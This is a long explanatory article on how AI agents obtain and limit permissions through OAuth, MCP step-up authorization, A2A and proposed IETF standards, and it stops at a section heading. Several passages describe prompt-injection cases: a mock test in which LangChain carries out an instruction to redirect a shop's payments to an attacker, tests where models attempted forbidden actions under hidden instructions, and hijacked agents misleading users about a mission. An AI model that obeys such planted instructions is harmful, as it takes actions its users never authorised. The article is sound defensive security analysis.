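Suppose Alice keeps her calendar at an invented service, `calendar.example`, which has the scopes `events:read` and `events:write`. Her agent has no token for it yet, so it sends its first request without one. The server refuses:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
    resource_metadata="https://calendar.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
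    scope="events:read"
```

The web address leads to a file that names the authorization server for this calendar. The last line lists the scopes the agent needs for what it just tried to do. The agent then sends Alice's browser to the authorization server with a request like this one, shown without some security parameters and without the encoding that web addresses require:

```
GET /authorize?response_type=code
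    &client_id=https://agent.example/client.json
    &resource=https://calendar.example
    &scope=events:read
```

The `client_id` is a web address where the authorization server can read a description of the agent, so the agent can connect without registering beforehand. This does not make the agent trustworthy. Dissanayaka (2026) stresses in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that the authorization server still has to decide which clients to accept.

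A server should name the scopes in its first refusal but does not have to. If it leaves them out, the client requests every scope in the `scopes_supported` list, which is in the same file as the authorization server's address. If that list is missing too, the client requests no particular scope.

The Model Context Protocol project intends `scopes_supported` to list only the minimum scopes needed for basic use. But a developer could easily take the name to mean every scope the server supports, and list them all. Clients that fall back on that list would then request full access when they first connect, even though nobody decided they need it.

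### One token for each server

In the `resource` line of the request, the agent tells the authorization server where it will use the token. The calendar must reject any token that was not issued for it. If Alice also connects her agent to a separate mail server, the agent needs a second token, and a malicious mail server cannot use that token to read her calendar.

An MCP server also must not pass the agent's token on to another service. This matters because many MCP servers connect agents to other services. If `calendar.example` fetched its data from Google Calendar, it would have to get its own token from Google, with Google's scopes.

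There would then be two grants. Alice's agent might hold only `events:read` at the MCP server, while the server held `calendar.events.owned` at Google. The narrow scope would limit the agent, but anyone who broke into the server could use the broader one. The companies that used Drift had a similar problem, since the safety of their data depended on the security of the vendor that held their tokens.

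### Asking for more during the task

With `events:read`, the agent finds Alice's meeting. When it tries to move it, the server refuses again, this time with a different code:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
    scope="events:write",
    resource_metadata="https://calendar.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
    error_description="Changing events requires write permission"
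```

This begins step-up authorization, in which a client asks for further scopes because the server refused an action. The agent combines the scopes it requested before with the ones in the refusal and sends Alice back to the authorization server:

```
GET /authorize?response_type=code
    &client_id=https://agent.example/client.json
    &resource=https://calendar.example
    &scope=events:read+events:write
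```

If Alice approves, the agent gets a new token and tries again to move the meeting. It should give up after a few failed attempts. When the server refuses a request, it should list every permission the action requires, so that Alice does not face several consent screens for one change.

As with other incremental requests, Alice can see why the agent is asking. But she is still deciding whether to grant `events:write`, which applies to every event the scope covers. By this point the agent has the meeting and the new date, but the request has no field for either.

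The specification allows a server to decide more precisely when to refuse, by working out the required scopes from the details of each call. `calendar.example` could therefore let an agent with `events:write` change a meeting's time but require a separate `events:invite` scope for changes to the guest list, even though the same tool does both. This would stop the agent from adding a stranger under a permission Alice gave for rescheduling. As with any scope, the server's developer has to think of the distinction and write a scope for it.

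### Why clients add scopes instead of replacing them

The rule about combining old and new scopes solves a problem developers found when they tried step-up authorization. In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Soormally describes a test at WunderGraph, which makes API software. The test used an official MCP example client and a server with two tools. One tool listed employees and required `employees:read`, and the other updated an employee's mood and required `employees:write`.

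The client connected with `employees:read` and listed the employees. When it tried the second tool, the server responded that the tool required `employees:write`. The client then requested only that scope, so its new token no longer included `employees:read`. The next request that needed the read scope failed, so the client requested `employees:read` and lost `employees:write`. This cycle repeated endlessly, and the browser opened for a new approval each time.

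MCP's earlier wording tried to prevent this by telling servers to include the client's existing scopes in each refusal. Soormally objected that a server would have to inspect the client's token to do so, and that the refusal would no longer show what the action itself required. The client was the better place to keep track, since it knows what it has already requested. The July 2026 revision took this approach, so a server now has to name only the scopes the current action needs, and the client adds them to those it has already requested.

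The fix also means that MCP's step-up procedure can add scopes to a grant but never remove them. After moving Alice's meeting, her agent keeps `events:write` and includes it in each later step-up request. OAuth lets a client ask for a narrower token when it refreshes an old one, but MCP's step-up procedure does not include this step.

The wording is also inconsistent. One passage tells clients to keep the scopes they were previously granted, while the step-by-step instructions refer to the scopes they previously requested. If Alice refused one of the requested scopes, a client that follows the instructions literally would put it back on her next consent screen, where she would have to notice it and refuse it again.

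The specification also requires servers to honour scope hierarchies. If `events:write` includes reading at `calendar.example`, the server must accept a token with only that scope when the agent wants to read. But the client cannot determine from the names whether one scope includes the other, so it will request both, and Alice may see two lines on the screen when one would be enough.

### Every server still chooses its own words

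MCP standardizes how a client learns which scopes to request and how it asks for them. The names and meanings of the scopes are up to each server. WunderGraph's product, for example, uses `mcp:connect` for connecting, `mcp:tools:read` for seeing the list of tools and `mcp:tools:call` for using them, in addition to scopes for particular tools. Another developer could divide access differently or use `mcp:tools:read` for something else. (MCP does have standard labels that describe tools, such as whether one only reads data, but they are hints and grant no access.)

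An agent can use a scope without knowing what it means. It copies the string from the refusal into its request, and the server accepts the resulting token. This is an improvement for software that connects to unfamiliar services. But the person reading the consent screen needs to know what the scope means, and the procedure does not explain it. If Alice connects her agent to five servers, she may see five different descriptions of "write".

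The scopes can also be as coarse as before, like the `repo` scope that GitHub's MCP server requires for reading the log of a failed job. Many servers may not distinguish between tools at all. In February 2026 a user reported that Cursor, a programming tool with an agent, offered no way to approve further scopes during a session (gurudatta-stripe (2026), in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*). The person who answered on Cursor's forum had trouble finding a server to test this on, because every server they used gave the agent the same permissions as the user's account.

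That is one person's experience, from before the July revision, but checks for individual tools did take work to add. In March 2026, *feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)* (SamMorrowDrums, 2026) proposed changing one of MCP's official software libraries so that a server's developer could list the scopes each tool requires. The library would then check the client's token for those scopes before the tool ran and, if any were missing, send the refusal itself.

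### More permission, but perhaps nobody there

Step-up authorization starts only when a scope is missing. If Alice approved `events:write` in the morning, her agent can delete events in the afternoon without further approval, whether or not she is at her desk. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that deletes a company's production database. The user granted the necessary scope three hours earlier, the token is valid, and the server has no standard way to check whether a person is still present.

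A separate OAuth standard, RFC 9470, lets a server refuse a request because the user signed in too long ago or with too weak a method. The client then sends the user to sign in again. MCP has not adopted this standard. RFC 9470 calls the procedure step-up *authentication*, which is easy to confuse with step-up *authorization*, in which a client requests broader scopes. WorkOS warns that an agent could make matters worse by mixing them up. If a server requires proof that a person is present and the agent responds by requesting broader scopes, the agent ends up with more power when nobody may be watching.

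A step-up request usually brings up a consent screen, and someone has to click on it. But MCP leaves this to the authorization server, which might issue the larger token without asking again if the user is still signed in and the server's policy allows it. Even a new click shows only that someone approved the scope. Dissanayaka notes that OAuth records consent once, when the client gets its grant, while an agent may make hundreds of later calls that the person never pictured.

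WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, recommends that developers build their own approval page for destructive actions. MCP lets a server pause a tool call and send the user to a web page, where the server can confirm who the user is, make them sign in again and show the exact action. The approval should work only once, for that user and with the same details. If it did not cover the details, an agent could get approval to delete one draft and use it to delete the whole folder.

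The calendar could show Alice such a page before deleting events or inviting outsiders. Unlike her consent screen, the page would show her the operation. But it would also add another prompt, and the experiments with Claude Code suggest that people stop reading prompts if they see too many.

### When the employer decides

Companies can now do without the consent screen. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, a Model Context Protocol extension that became stable in June 2026, moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the system employees use to sign in to work applications. The protocol's project announced the extension as an answer to repeated consent prompts, which companies had described as one of the biggest difficulties in connecting agents to their services.

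Suppose Alice uses the same calendar service at work. An administrator has approved the calendar's MCP server for her department. When she signs in to her agent with her work account, the agent receives proof of who she is. It presents this proof to the identity provider with a request along these lines, abridged from a sample by WorkOS:

```
POST /oauth2/token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.alices-company.example

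grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&resource=https://calendar.example/
&scope=events:read+events:write
&audience=https://auth.calendar.example/
&requested_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:id-jag
&subject_token=eyJraWQiOiJzMTZ0...
```

The identity provider checks the company's policy, which can depend on Alice's department, her role or other conditions. If the policy allows the connection, the provider returns a signed statement called an ID-JAG. The agent exchanges this for an access token at the calendar's own authorization server. Alice sees no consent screen from the calendar, and the connection may already be there the first time she opens the agent.

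According to IETF's *ID JWT Authz Grant* (2026), the draft standard behind the extension, the calendar's authorization server decides whether to accept the statement and which scopes to allow. The agent therefore gets only the access that both the company and the calendar service accept.

This removes a screen that many employees would not have read and lets a company cut off an employee's access in one place. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes the cutoff as immediate, though a token the agent already holds might keep working until it expires if the server does not check for revocation.

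But the administrator sees the same scope names Alice would have seen. Each server defines its own, so someone in the company has to find out what `events:write` covers at each service. The administrator also decides on access for a whole group of employees, so a colleague who only wants the agent to read out the day's appointments may get the same write access as Alice.

The extension is off by default, and clients and servers have to add support for it. Okta was the first identity provider to support it. At launch, the clients included Claude and the code editor Visual Studio Code, and the servers included Asana, Atlassian, Canva and Figma. A company that turns it on still needs a separate rule to stop employees from connecting unapproved tools through ordinary OAuth, as the employee at Vercel did.

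### When one agent asks another

MCP connects an agent to tools, and a second standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), connects it to other agents, which may belong to different companies. Google introduced A2A, and version 1.0 came out in March 2026. Suppose Bob is coming to Alice's meeting and his company has its own scheduling agent. Alice's agent could use A2A to ask that agent whether Bob is free on Friday and have it update his calendar.

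An A2A agent publishes a description of itself, the Agent Card, which lists its skills and the ways in which others can sign in to use it. Bob's scheduling agent might include this:

```json
"securitySchemes": {
  "company-login": {
    "oauth2SecurityScheme": {
      "flows": {
        "authorizationCode": {
          "authorizationUrl": "https://login.bobs-company.example/authorize",
          "tokenUrl": "https://login.bobs-company.example/token",
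          "scopes": {
            "availability:read": "See when staff are free",
            "meetings:book": "Book and move meetings"
          }
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

OAuth is one of several options here, alongside API keys and certificates. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also lets a card state what each skill requires, so the skill for suggesting times could need only `availability:read`. According to NVIDIA's *Agent-to-Agent (A2A) Authentication for NeMo Agent Toolkit*, the toolkit's client reads the card and sends the user's browser to the authorization server, and the user approves the scopes on an ordinary consent page.

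Each agent's developer again chooses the scope names, which also vary in precision. In November 2025, before A2A version 1.0, *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) listed insufficiently fine scopes among A2A's known weaknesses, though the researchers drew this from earlier literature and did not test A2A themselves. Scopes can still be coarse under version 1.0. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, Google's service accepts the scope `cloud-platform`, which covers Google's cloud services generally, both for cancelling a task and for setting up notifications about one.

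An A2A request also has no field for the skill the caller wants to use. Alice's agent sends a message in ordinary language, perhaps "Please move Bob's Thursday meeting with Alice to Friday", and Bob's agent works out what to do. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains why this is a problem for access control. The card may tie `meetings:book` to the booking skill, but a security system between the companies cannot tell from the request whether the caller is asking for that skill. Bob's agent has to match the request to the skill itself, using a language model that an attacker might mislead.

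AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents, suggests an optional field in which the caller names the skill, the action and the object. This field should only narrow the caller's access. If the receiving agent treated it as proof of permission, a caller could get more access by claiming it.

### Pausing for approval

Version 1.0 of A2A lets an agent pause a task to ask for authorization. If Bob's agent isn't allowed to move meetings with outside guests on its own, it can mark the task as waiting for approval and explain why. Alice's agent can then pass the question to Alice, or to another agent that gave it the work. In a long chain, each task pauses until the question reaches someone who can answer.

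This gives agents that work for hours or days a regular way to ask a question they could not have asked at the start. But A2A does not define what the answer means. A working draft of the specification, quoted by AGNTCY, leaves open what an approval covers, how long it lasts and how to withdraw it. Agents may not assume that an approval also covers later messages in the same task unless the developer, the credential issuer or an extension has established that it does.

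If Alice replies "yes", Bob's agent might therefore take it as permission for one change, while another company's agent might take it as permission to keep rearranging the meeting until everyone is free. The question she is answering is also free text, written by the agent that wants the access.

AGNTCY's own tools handle part of this with rules for individual tools. An administrator can allow an agent to use `gmail_find_email`, forbid another tool and require approval for a third. The system checks the rules on each call, so a change can take effect immediately instead of when the token expires. However, these permissions do not end with the task, and a rule about a tool's name does not limit what the agent does with the tool.

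### What agent frameworks check

Most developers build agents with a framework, a software library that passes information to the language model and runs the tools the model chooses. The framework can inspect every call before sending it, including the recipient of an email or the amount of a payment, so it could stop a call that the scope allows but the user would not want.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined whether three widely used libraries do this by default. The audit compared fixed versions of their public source code and asked whether anything checks the values in a call against a policy, after the model has produced the call and before the tool runs. None of them did:

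| Framework | What limits a call by default | What the model can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool must exist, and its inputs usually must have the right format | Any values in that format |
| LlamaIndex | The tool must exist | Any values |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The developer must have enabled the action, and the Stripe key must permit it | Amounts, customers, prices and web addresses for redirects |

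The developer decides which tools the agent gets, and the model decides how to use them. Checking the format of a tool call's arguments does not help much, because an attacker's email address has the same format as the intended recipient's.

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a tool for changing the account that receives a shop's money. The payment system was a mock-up, and a fixed instruction to switch to an attacker's account stood in for the model. LangChain carried out the instruction. The test shows what the framework does with a bad call, but not how often a real model would make one. In related tests with hidden instructions, run in a sealed environment, 12 cheaper models attempted the forbidden action 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 leading models. Rates varied widely between individual models.

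The audit covers defaults in public code. Developers can add their own checks or require human approval, and Stripe's servers may apply rules that the toolkit's code does not show. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, reached a similar result for LangGraph and two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of the other two, and found no built-in authorization in any of them. They also note that none of these frameworks claims to be an authorization system. Both papers present a product or tool that fills the gap, so their authors had a reason to emphasise it, but anyone can check the finding against the source code.

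Dantuluri and Sundi rated MCP somewhat higher because its servers check tokens outside the language model and each token works at only one server. But an attacker who controls an agent can use any scope in the agent's token. MCP also cannot ensure that an agent passes on only part of its access when it hands work to another agent.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is a program that checks each call against a policy the developer writes in advance. For the shop, the policy lists the approved bank accounts, so ScopeGate blocked the attacker's account. It also blocked all 48 calls designed to get around it and, in another test, allowed all 10 legitimate calls.

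A fixed list suits a shop that always uses the same account, but it suits Alice's request less well. Mellafe Zuvic requires that the policy stay unchanged throughout the conversation and contain nothing the model has produced, so that an attacker can't edit it through the model. But Alice's agent learns who is coming to the meeting only after she has asked it to email them. The developer could allow emails to everyone in her contacts, including people who are not invited, or have the agent ask her to confirm the addresses.

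A framework that does record such a confirmation must also store it safely. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends storing approvals, and a count of how often the agent has used them, outside the text that the model works from. Agent software may shorten or replay that text after an error. If Alice's approval were recorded only in that text, an agent allowed to send one message could lose track of having sent it and send it again.

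## What would the proposed new standards for agents change?

Without a common method, each framework's developers have to build their own checks and approval records. Since 2025, engineers have submitted many proposals to the IETF to standardize agents' access. Most would change how an agent identifies itself, when it asks for access or what its token contains, but would change the permission vocabulary much less. One adds shared fields for limits, such as a maximum number of requests per hour, but under every proposal each service still chooses its own names for what an agent may do.

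### How official is a draft?

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, the IETF's name for a working document. An individual draft is backed only by its authors, and the IETF's document database labels it "not endorsed by the IETF". *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Bormann, 2026), which the OAuth working group discussed in September, has this label. A draft expires after six months unless its authors publish a new version.

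A draft becomes more official when a working group adopts it. Someone first asks on the group's mailing list whether members support adoption. On 3 December 2026, for example, Shekh-Yusef (2026), in *Cal for adoption*, asked the OAuth group whether it supported adopting a draft for a setting that would let an authorization server announce that it requires protection against stolen tokens. After adopting a draft, the group takes over the text and can still change it heavily or abandon it.

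Adoption by a working group is an early step toward becoming a standard. Lodderstedt and colleagues last revised their individual draft of RAR, the OAuth extension for structured requests, in November 2019. IETF's *I-D Action* (2020) announced RAR as a working-group document the following January, and it became a standard more than three years later.

An adopted draft has a file name that begins with `draft-ietf`, followed by the working group's name. Of the proposals compared below, only AIMS, a guide to combining existing standards, has such a name. The heading at the top of a draft is less reliable, since the gap analysis by Chen and colleagues has "OAuth Working Group" there even though the group has not adopted it.

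### What OAuth lacks, according to the gap analysis

Chen and colleagues go through tasks that people might give an agent and list what OAuth cannot do for each, but they propose no solution. Their draft is valid until 13 February 2027.

In their picnic example, the assistant comes back a day later for permission to book a park, and the user can only approve or refuse. She may want to know which park it chose and whether there is a fee, but an authorization server has no standard way to pause the request while she asks. MCP and A2A can pause a task, but they do so outside OAuth's approval process. The agent also has no standard way to attach a reason to its request. Chen and colleagues suggest a cryptographically signed note that the server could verify, explaining that the request is for the picnic she mentioned on Monday, though the signature would only show who wrote the note and not whether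 it was true.

If she calls off the picnic, she cannot withdraw only the access granted for it. OAuth's revocation standard cancels one token at a time, so the agent's developer would have to record which tokens the agent used for each task.

Two other examples concern the vocabulary more directly. In the first, a home agent is allowed to turn on the lights at 7 am on weekdays. A provider could define a scope for the brightness of one bedroom lamp, but a house with hundreds of devices would then need thousands of scopes, and none of them would include the time. In the second, a researcher's agent downloads hundreds of papers from a database, which flags the downloads as a possible attack and locks the account. The researcher might have wanted to allow 100 papers an hour, but a scope cannot express that limit. OAuth also has no standard label that would have identified the client to the database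 as an agent.

RAR could express the hours and the download limit if the services defined suitable types, so these examples are stronger criticisms of scopes than of OAuth as a whole. Chen and colleagues describe a problem that also applies to RAR. Even if a user approves structured limits in advance, services have no common way to check that a later action stays within them. There is also no standard record proving that she agreed to this particular park at this price. Payment mandates are meant to supply such a record for purchases.

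### Collecting a task's scopes in advance

Jia and Peng (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows*, try to reduce the number of interruptions. Theirs is an individual draft that expires on 15 February 2027. Under MCP, an agent usually learns which scope a tool needs when the server refuses a call. Jia and Peng would add this information to the tool's description, so the agent could read it beforehand. At Alice's invented calendar service, a description might look like this:

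```json
{
  "name": "move_event",
  "description": "Change the time of an event",
  "input_schema": { ... },
  "security": {
    "type": ["oauth2"],
    "scopes": ["events:write"]
  }
}
```

The agent plans the task and looks up the scopes for every tool it expects to use. It then groups them by authorization server, removes duplicates and sends one request to each server. Alice would approve her calendar scopes once, before the agent started. If her mail were with a different provider, she would see a second consent screen.

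The agent may also drop a scope that another scope includes, but only if the provider has defined such a hierarchy. The new `security` entry has no field for publishing the hierarchy, so the agent has to learn it some other way. A fixed list also doesn't suit a server that determines the required scope from the details of a call. If `calendar.example` required `events:invite` only for changes to the guest list, the agent would have to request that scope every time or request it only after a call was refused.

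The method works best when the agent can predict its own steps. The picnic assistant could not, since it had to find a park before it knew where to book. It would need to ask again later or request more than it was likely to use, and requesting too much is how conventional apps ended up with surplus scopes. Jia and Peng keep step-up authorization as a fallback for agents that need to ask again.

They also warn that an agent that gets all its access at the start still holds the scopes for the first step while it carries out the last. They recommend that the agent exchange its token for a narrower one after each step and revoke what remains at the end. This would improve on MCP's step-up procedure, which only adds scopes.

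People may also approve a long list without understanding it. Jia and Peng recommend grouping the permissions by step, so that Alice might see `events:write` under "Move the meeting". However, they do not define a way for the agent to send the steps to the authorization server, which receives the same list of strings as before.

### Putting limits in the token

The most direct change to the vocabulary comes from Cruz (2026), in *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0*, an individual draft that expired on 11 August 2026. A profile is a set of rules for using an existing standard. (Fane's *OpenA2A Agent Authorization Protocol* is an unrelated proposal with the same abbreviation.)

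The profile adds typed fields to an access token. One of them lists the agent's capabilities, each of which combines an action with limits on its use. For Alice's agent, with an invented action name, it might contain this:

```json
"aap_capabilities": [
  {
    "action": "calendar.move_event",
    "constraints": {
      "max_requests_per_hour": 1,
      "time_window": {
        "start": "2026-12-07T09:00:00Z",
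        "end": "2026-12-07T10:00:00Z"
      }
    }
  }
]
```

The resource server checks these limits on every call, so the agent cannot get around them. Other fields identify the agent and its task, and list the actions that need a person's approval. For instance, an agent might be allowed to write drafts but need approval to publish them.

Another field sets the delegation depth, the number of times the access can be passed on. With a limit of two, Alice's agent could pass part of its access to a second agent, which could pass part of that to a third, but the third could not pass it on. The authorization server counts each step and reduces the privileges. MCP lacks this control.

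RAR can express similar limits, but each provider has to define its own fields. Cruz supplies some of these fields, so a limit on requests per hour could be written the same way for a calendar and an academic database. Each service would still define its own actions, such as `calendar.move_event`.

Resource servers that have not adopted the profile ignore the added fields. This makes the profile easier to introduce, but it can also leave the limits unenforced. If Alice's token also contained the ordinary scope `events:write`, a calendar service that had not adopted the profile would accept any number of changes to her events until the token expired. RAR is safer in this respect because an authorization server must reject fields it does not recognise. An organisation using Cruz's profile would need to know which services enforced it before relying on the limits.

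The profile also seems to fit a company's own agents better than Alice's. Agents get their tokens through OAuth's client credentials flow, in which the client signs in as itself. No user sees a consent screen, so someone else must have chosen the agent's capabilities.

### Two proposals called AAuth

Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, now proposes a separate protocol for agents. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) gives every agent its own identifier and cryptographic key. The agent signs each request, which lets it contact a service where nobody has registered it, and no one can use a stolen token without the agent's key. The proposal is an individual draft, valid until 7 February 2027.

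AAuth also introduces a person server, a system that represents the user and tracks what she has approved. An agent can send it a mission, a description in ordinary language of what the agent intends to do. Alice's agent might propose to find her meeting with Bob, move it to Friday and email the attendees. She could ask who the attendees were and have the agent revise the proposal before she approved it.

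After that, nobody can alter the approved text, because the person server identifies it by a hash. When the agent requests access to the calendar, the person server evaluates it using the mission and a log of what has happened so far. Once the mission appears complete, the agent sends Alice a summary, and she can end the mission or ask further questions. These steps address several gaps that Chen and colleagues list, including the lost context and the missing chance to ask.

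But under Hardt's proposal, a person or an AI has to decide whether a request fits the mission. Hardt argues that this makes it possible to govern decisions that fixed rules cannot capture. However, an AI could misread what the user authorised, as Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code sometimes did. The agent also writes the proposal and answers Alice's questions, so a hijacked agent could mislead her.

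The service receives only a reference to the mission. The agent's request for access still lists scopes, such as `data.read data.write` in Hardt's example. AAuth shares some scopes with OpenID Connect, the sign-in system built on OAuth, but these cover information about the user, such as an email address. The protocol's first version, *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), left all other scopes to each service.

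An extension, *AAuth Rich Resource Requests (R3)* (Hardt, 2026), makes these requests more precise by letting an agent name the exact tools or API methods it wants to use. In the calendar example in *AAuth Explorer*, the calendar first publishes a link to a machine-readable list of what it offers, which could be its MCP tools or an OpenAPI description of its API. The agent picks names from that list instead of guessing which scope to request. The agent's token then records what it may use, so the calendar can check a call without contacting another server.

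R3 calls these formats vocabularies. It has seven standard ones, and third parties can add more. A vocabulary tells an agent how to read a service's list, but the service chooses the names on it, as with RAR types. Alice's permission would match the API more closely than a scope does, but the API itself is a large part of why scopes are coarse.

The other *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) proposes an extension to OAuth for people who contact an agent by phone or text message and therefore cannot open a consent screen. The agent asks for personal details during the conversation and uses them to obtain an access token. Rosenberg and White's main concern is that the language model might invent details that match someone else, giving the caller access to another person's account. The individual draft expired in April 2026.

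This version changes how a person proves who they are but appears to leave the scopes unchanged. Its forerunner, *AAuth* (White, 2025), dealt more with the vocabulary, adding natural-language descriptions of scopes and a field for the agent's reason for the request. The picnic planner would have seen why her assistant wanted to book a park, though she would have had to trust that the agent's stated reason was true.

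### Combining the standards that exist

AIMS (AI Identity Management System) is based on the view that OAuth and related standards already provide most of what agents need. Its developers, writing in IDPro's *Assembly Required*, call the problem an "assembly gap" because the parts exist but nobody has explained how to put them together. They treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running program with its own identity, which large companies already know how to manage.

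An early version of *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026) describes how to apply existing standards and defines no new protocol. It was an informational document, so even the final version might only give advice. AIMS has nevertheless gone further through the IETF than the other proposals, and is now a document of the Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) working group (Flanagan, 2026, *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*).

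AIMS changes the permission vocabulary the least. An agent that followed it would identify itself more reliably but would still ask for the scopes or RAR types that each provider already had.

| Proposal | Who defines the terms | Can it limit values? | What the user sees | Does it work without prior agreement between services? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope aggregation (Jia and Peng) | Each provider | No | One list of scopes per provider, ideally grouped by step | Partly. The agent can look up the scopes, but the provider has to accept it as a client |
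| AAP (Cruz) | Each service names its actions; the profile supplies some limits | Yes, such as request rates and times | No initial consent screen, but approval prompts for certain actions | No. The service has to know the profile |
| AAuth (Hardt) | Each service | In the wording of the mission, but not in scopes | The mission in ordinary language, with a chance to ask questions | Mostly. Some services first need to establish trust with the person server |
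| AAuth (Rosenberg and White) | Each provider | No | A conversation by phone or text | No. The authorization server has to support the new method |
| AIMS | Each provider | Only through existing standards such as RAR | Depends on the standards used | Depends on the standards used |

Cruz's proposal includes limits such as one request per hour, which a service can easily enforce but Alice never sees. Under Hardt's, Alice can read and question a mission, but the calendar cannot enforce its wording directly. A vocabulary that Alice can read and the calendar can enforce would have to connect the sentence she approves to fields the calendar checks. None of the five proposals provides a common way to do that.

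### What the standards bodies worked on in autumn 2026

The OAuth working group spent part of the autumn on the problem of stolen tokens. At its online meeting on 14 September, it discussed the draft on HTTP message signatures. Flanagan explains that the draft would tie a token to a cryptographic key held by the client, which would have to sign its requests. OAuth already has one way to do this, called DPoP, and the group's December question about adoption was about a DPoP setting.

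This work would have helped the companies that used Drift, since the attackers could not have used the tokens without the keys. It would not help if the agent followed a malicious instruction, because the agent would sign the request with the right key. It also leaves the scopes unchanged.

*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the identification of agents came up repeatedly at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, in the OAuth and WIMSE groups and in a session called AUDIT. That session was a preliminary meeting on whether and how to set up a new group on recording what agents do with the access people delegate to them. The IETF agenda ruled out presentations of proposed solutions and set aside half an hour to debate what the group should cover.

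The OpenID Foundation is considering a new protocol as well as changes to existing ones. Flanagan reports that Hardt's AAuth is now an input to the Foundation's work. In an October 2025 paper, summarised in Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), the Foundation recommended that agents stop impersonating their users and act with delegated authority instead.

If an agent uses an employee's token to export a customer list, the service's log shows only that the employee did it. OAuth's token exchange standard, published in 2020, can put both identities in one token, with `sub` for the person and `act` for the agent acting for them. Darinor writes that most agent systems do not use it. A service that could distinguish the agent from the person could also apply different rules to them, such as the lower download limit that might have kept the researcher's account open.

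The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also concentrated on identity. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued that agents need a strong identity foundation. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out principles for the systems that would manage those identities. It was the second post in a series on agent identity, authentication and authorization.

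These bodies have good reason to begin with identity, because a service cannot enforce limits on an agent it can't recognize. Identity is also easier to standardize than permissions, because a signature is valid or invalid everywhere, while "write" can reasonably mean different things for a calendar and a bank account.

### Should agents get a new protocol?

Hardt argues that a new protocol is needed because OAuth was designed for software whose needs are known in advance. A developer registers a client with each provider and chooses its scopes before the client makes its first request. A client identifier issued by Google does not work with GitHub. An agent, however, may discover a service in the middle of a task, need a decision hours after its user has left, and have to explain what it is doing. OAuth can handle each of these cases with a separate extension, but providers may not all support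 the same extensions.

Part of this argument has weakened because MCP clients can already use an authorization server without registering with it first. If the OAuth group adopted message signatures, OAuth would also gain one of AAuth's main protections.

AIMS makes the opposite case. It objects that each new proposal for agents reinvents token formats and credential management, which OAuth already handles on an enormous scale. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) also works within OAuth, covering consent, narrower tokens for delegated work and protection against theft without adding any new token fields or server addresses. When the OAuth mailing list discussed Rosenberg and White's draft, *Re: Review of draft-rosenberg-oauth-aauth-00* (2025) pointed out that an existing standard, CIBA, already covers user consent. With CIBA, an authorization server can ask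 for approval on the user's phone while the client waits.

An extension has a practical advantage for Alice because her mail and calendar are at Google, which already runs OAuth and could add one feature at a time. With AAuth, she would also need a person server. Hardt expects services to adopt the protocol in stages and says they could begin by checking agents' signatures. But Alice would get little from missions until her agent and person server supported them and her services accepted the resulting tokens.

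Missions are still the best argument for something new, because they follow a task across several services, while an OAuth grant belongs to one authorization server. White's forerunner shows that OAuth can carry an explanation from the agent, and Jia and Peng's method can gather the scopes for a whole task. Neither gives Alice one place to see the calendar and email requests together, ask about them, and end both when the meeting has moved. That would require a system that works across providers, though it might be possible to build one on top of OAuth.

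## Can software work out the smallest set of permissions for a task?

All of these proposals still require someone or something to work out which of a service's permissions a task needs. In December 2025 Zhu and colleagues introduced MiniScope, a program that calculates this from the provider's documentation. They used it to compare ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors, as described earlier. Once someone has assigned a weight to each scope, MiniScope finds the set with the lowest total weight that is sufficient for the task. But Xu showed in October 2026 that some tasks have several sufficient sets of permissions and no smallest one, so the choice depends on which risk matters more.

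### Putting scopes in order

MiniScope begins with a table of the scopes each API method accepts. It reverses the table to list the methods each scope allows, then compares the scopes in pairs. If one scope allows every method another does and more, it goes above the other in a hierarchy. This step ignores the scopes' names and descriptions and uses no language model.

Google Calendar's scopes form a single tree, and their names are a poor guide to it. In each of these pairs, the scope that sounds narrower allows more methods:

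| Sounds broader | Allows more methods |
|---|---|
| `calendar.events.readonly` | `calendar.events.owned.readonly` |
| `calendar.events` | `calendar.events.owned` |
| `calendar.freebusy` | `calendar.events.freebusy` |

Microsoft's Outlook has a similar trap. `Mail.Read` looks like a part of `Mail.ReadWrite`, but the two are not nested.

The Calendar hierarchy also shows a weakness in MiniScope, which counts the API methods a scope allows but not the objects those methods reach. `calendar.events.owned` allows more methods than `calendar.events`, but only on calendars that Alice owns. If her agent needs to move a meeting, MiniScope will choose `calendar.events` because it allows fewer methods. The agent could then also change events on calendars that colleagues share with her. Going by Google's descriptions, `calendar.events.owned` would have been the narrower choice.

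### Solving a small case by hand

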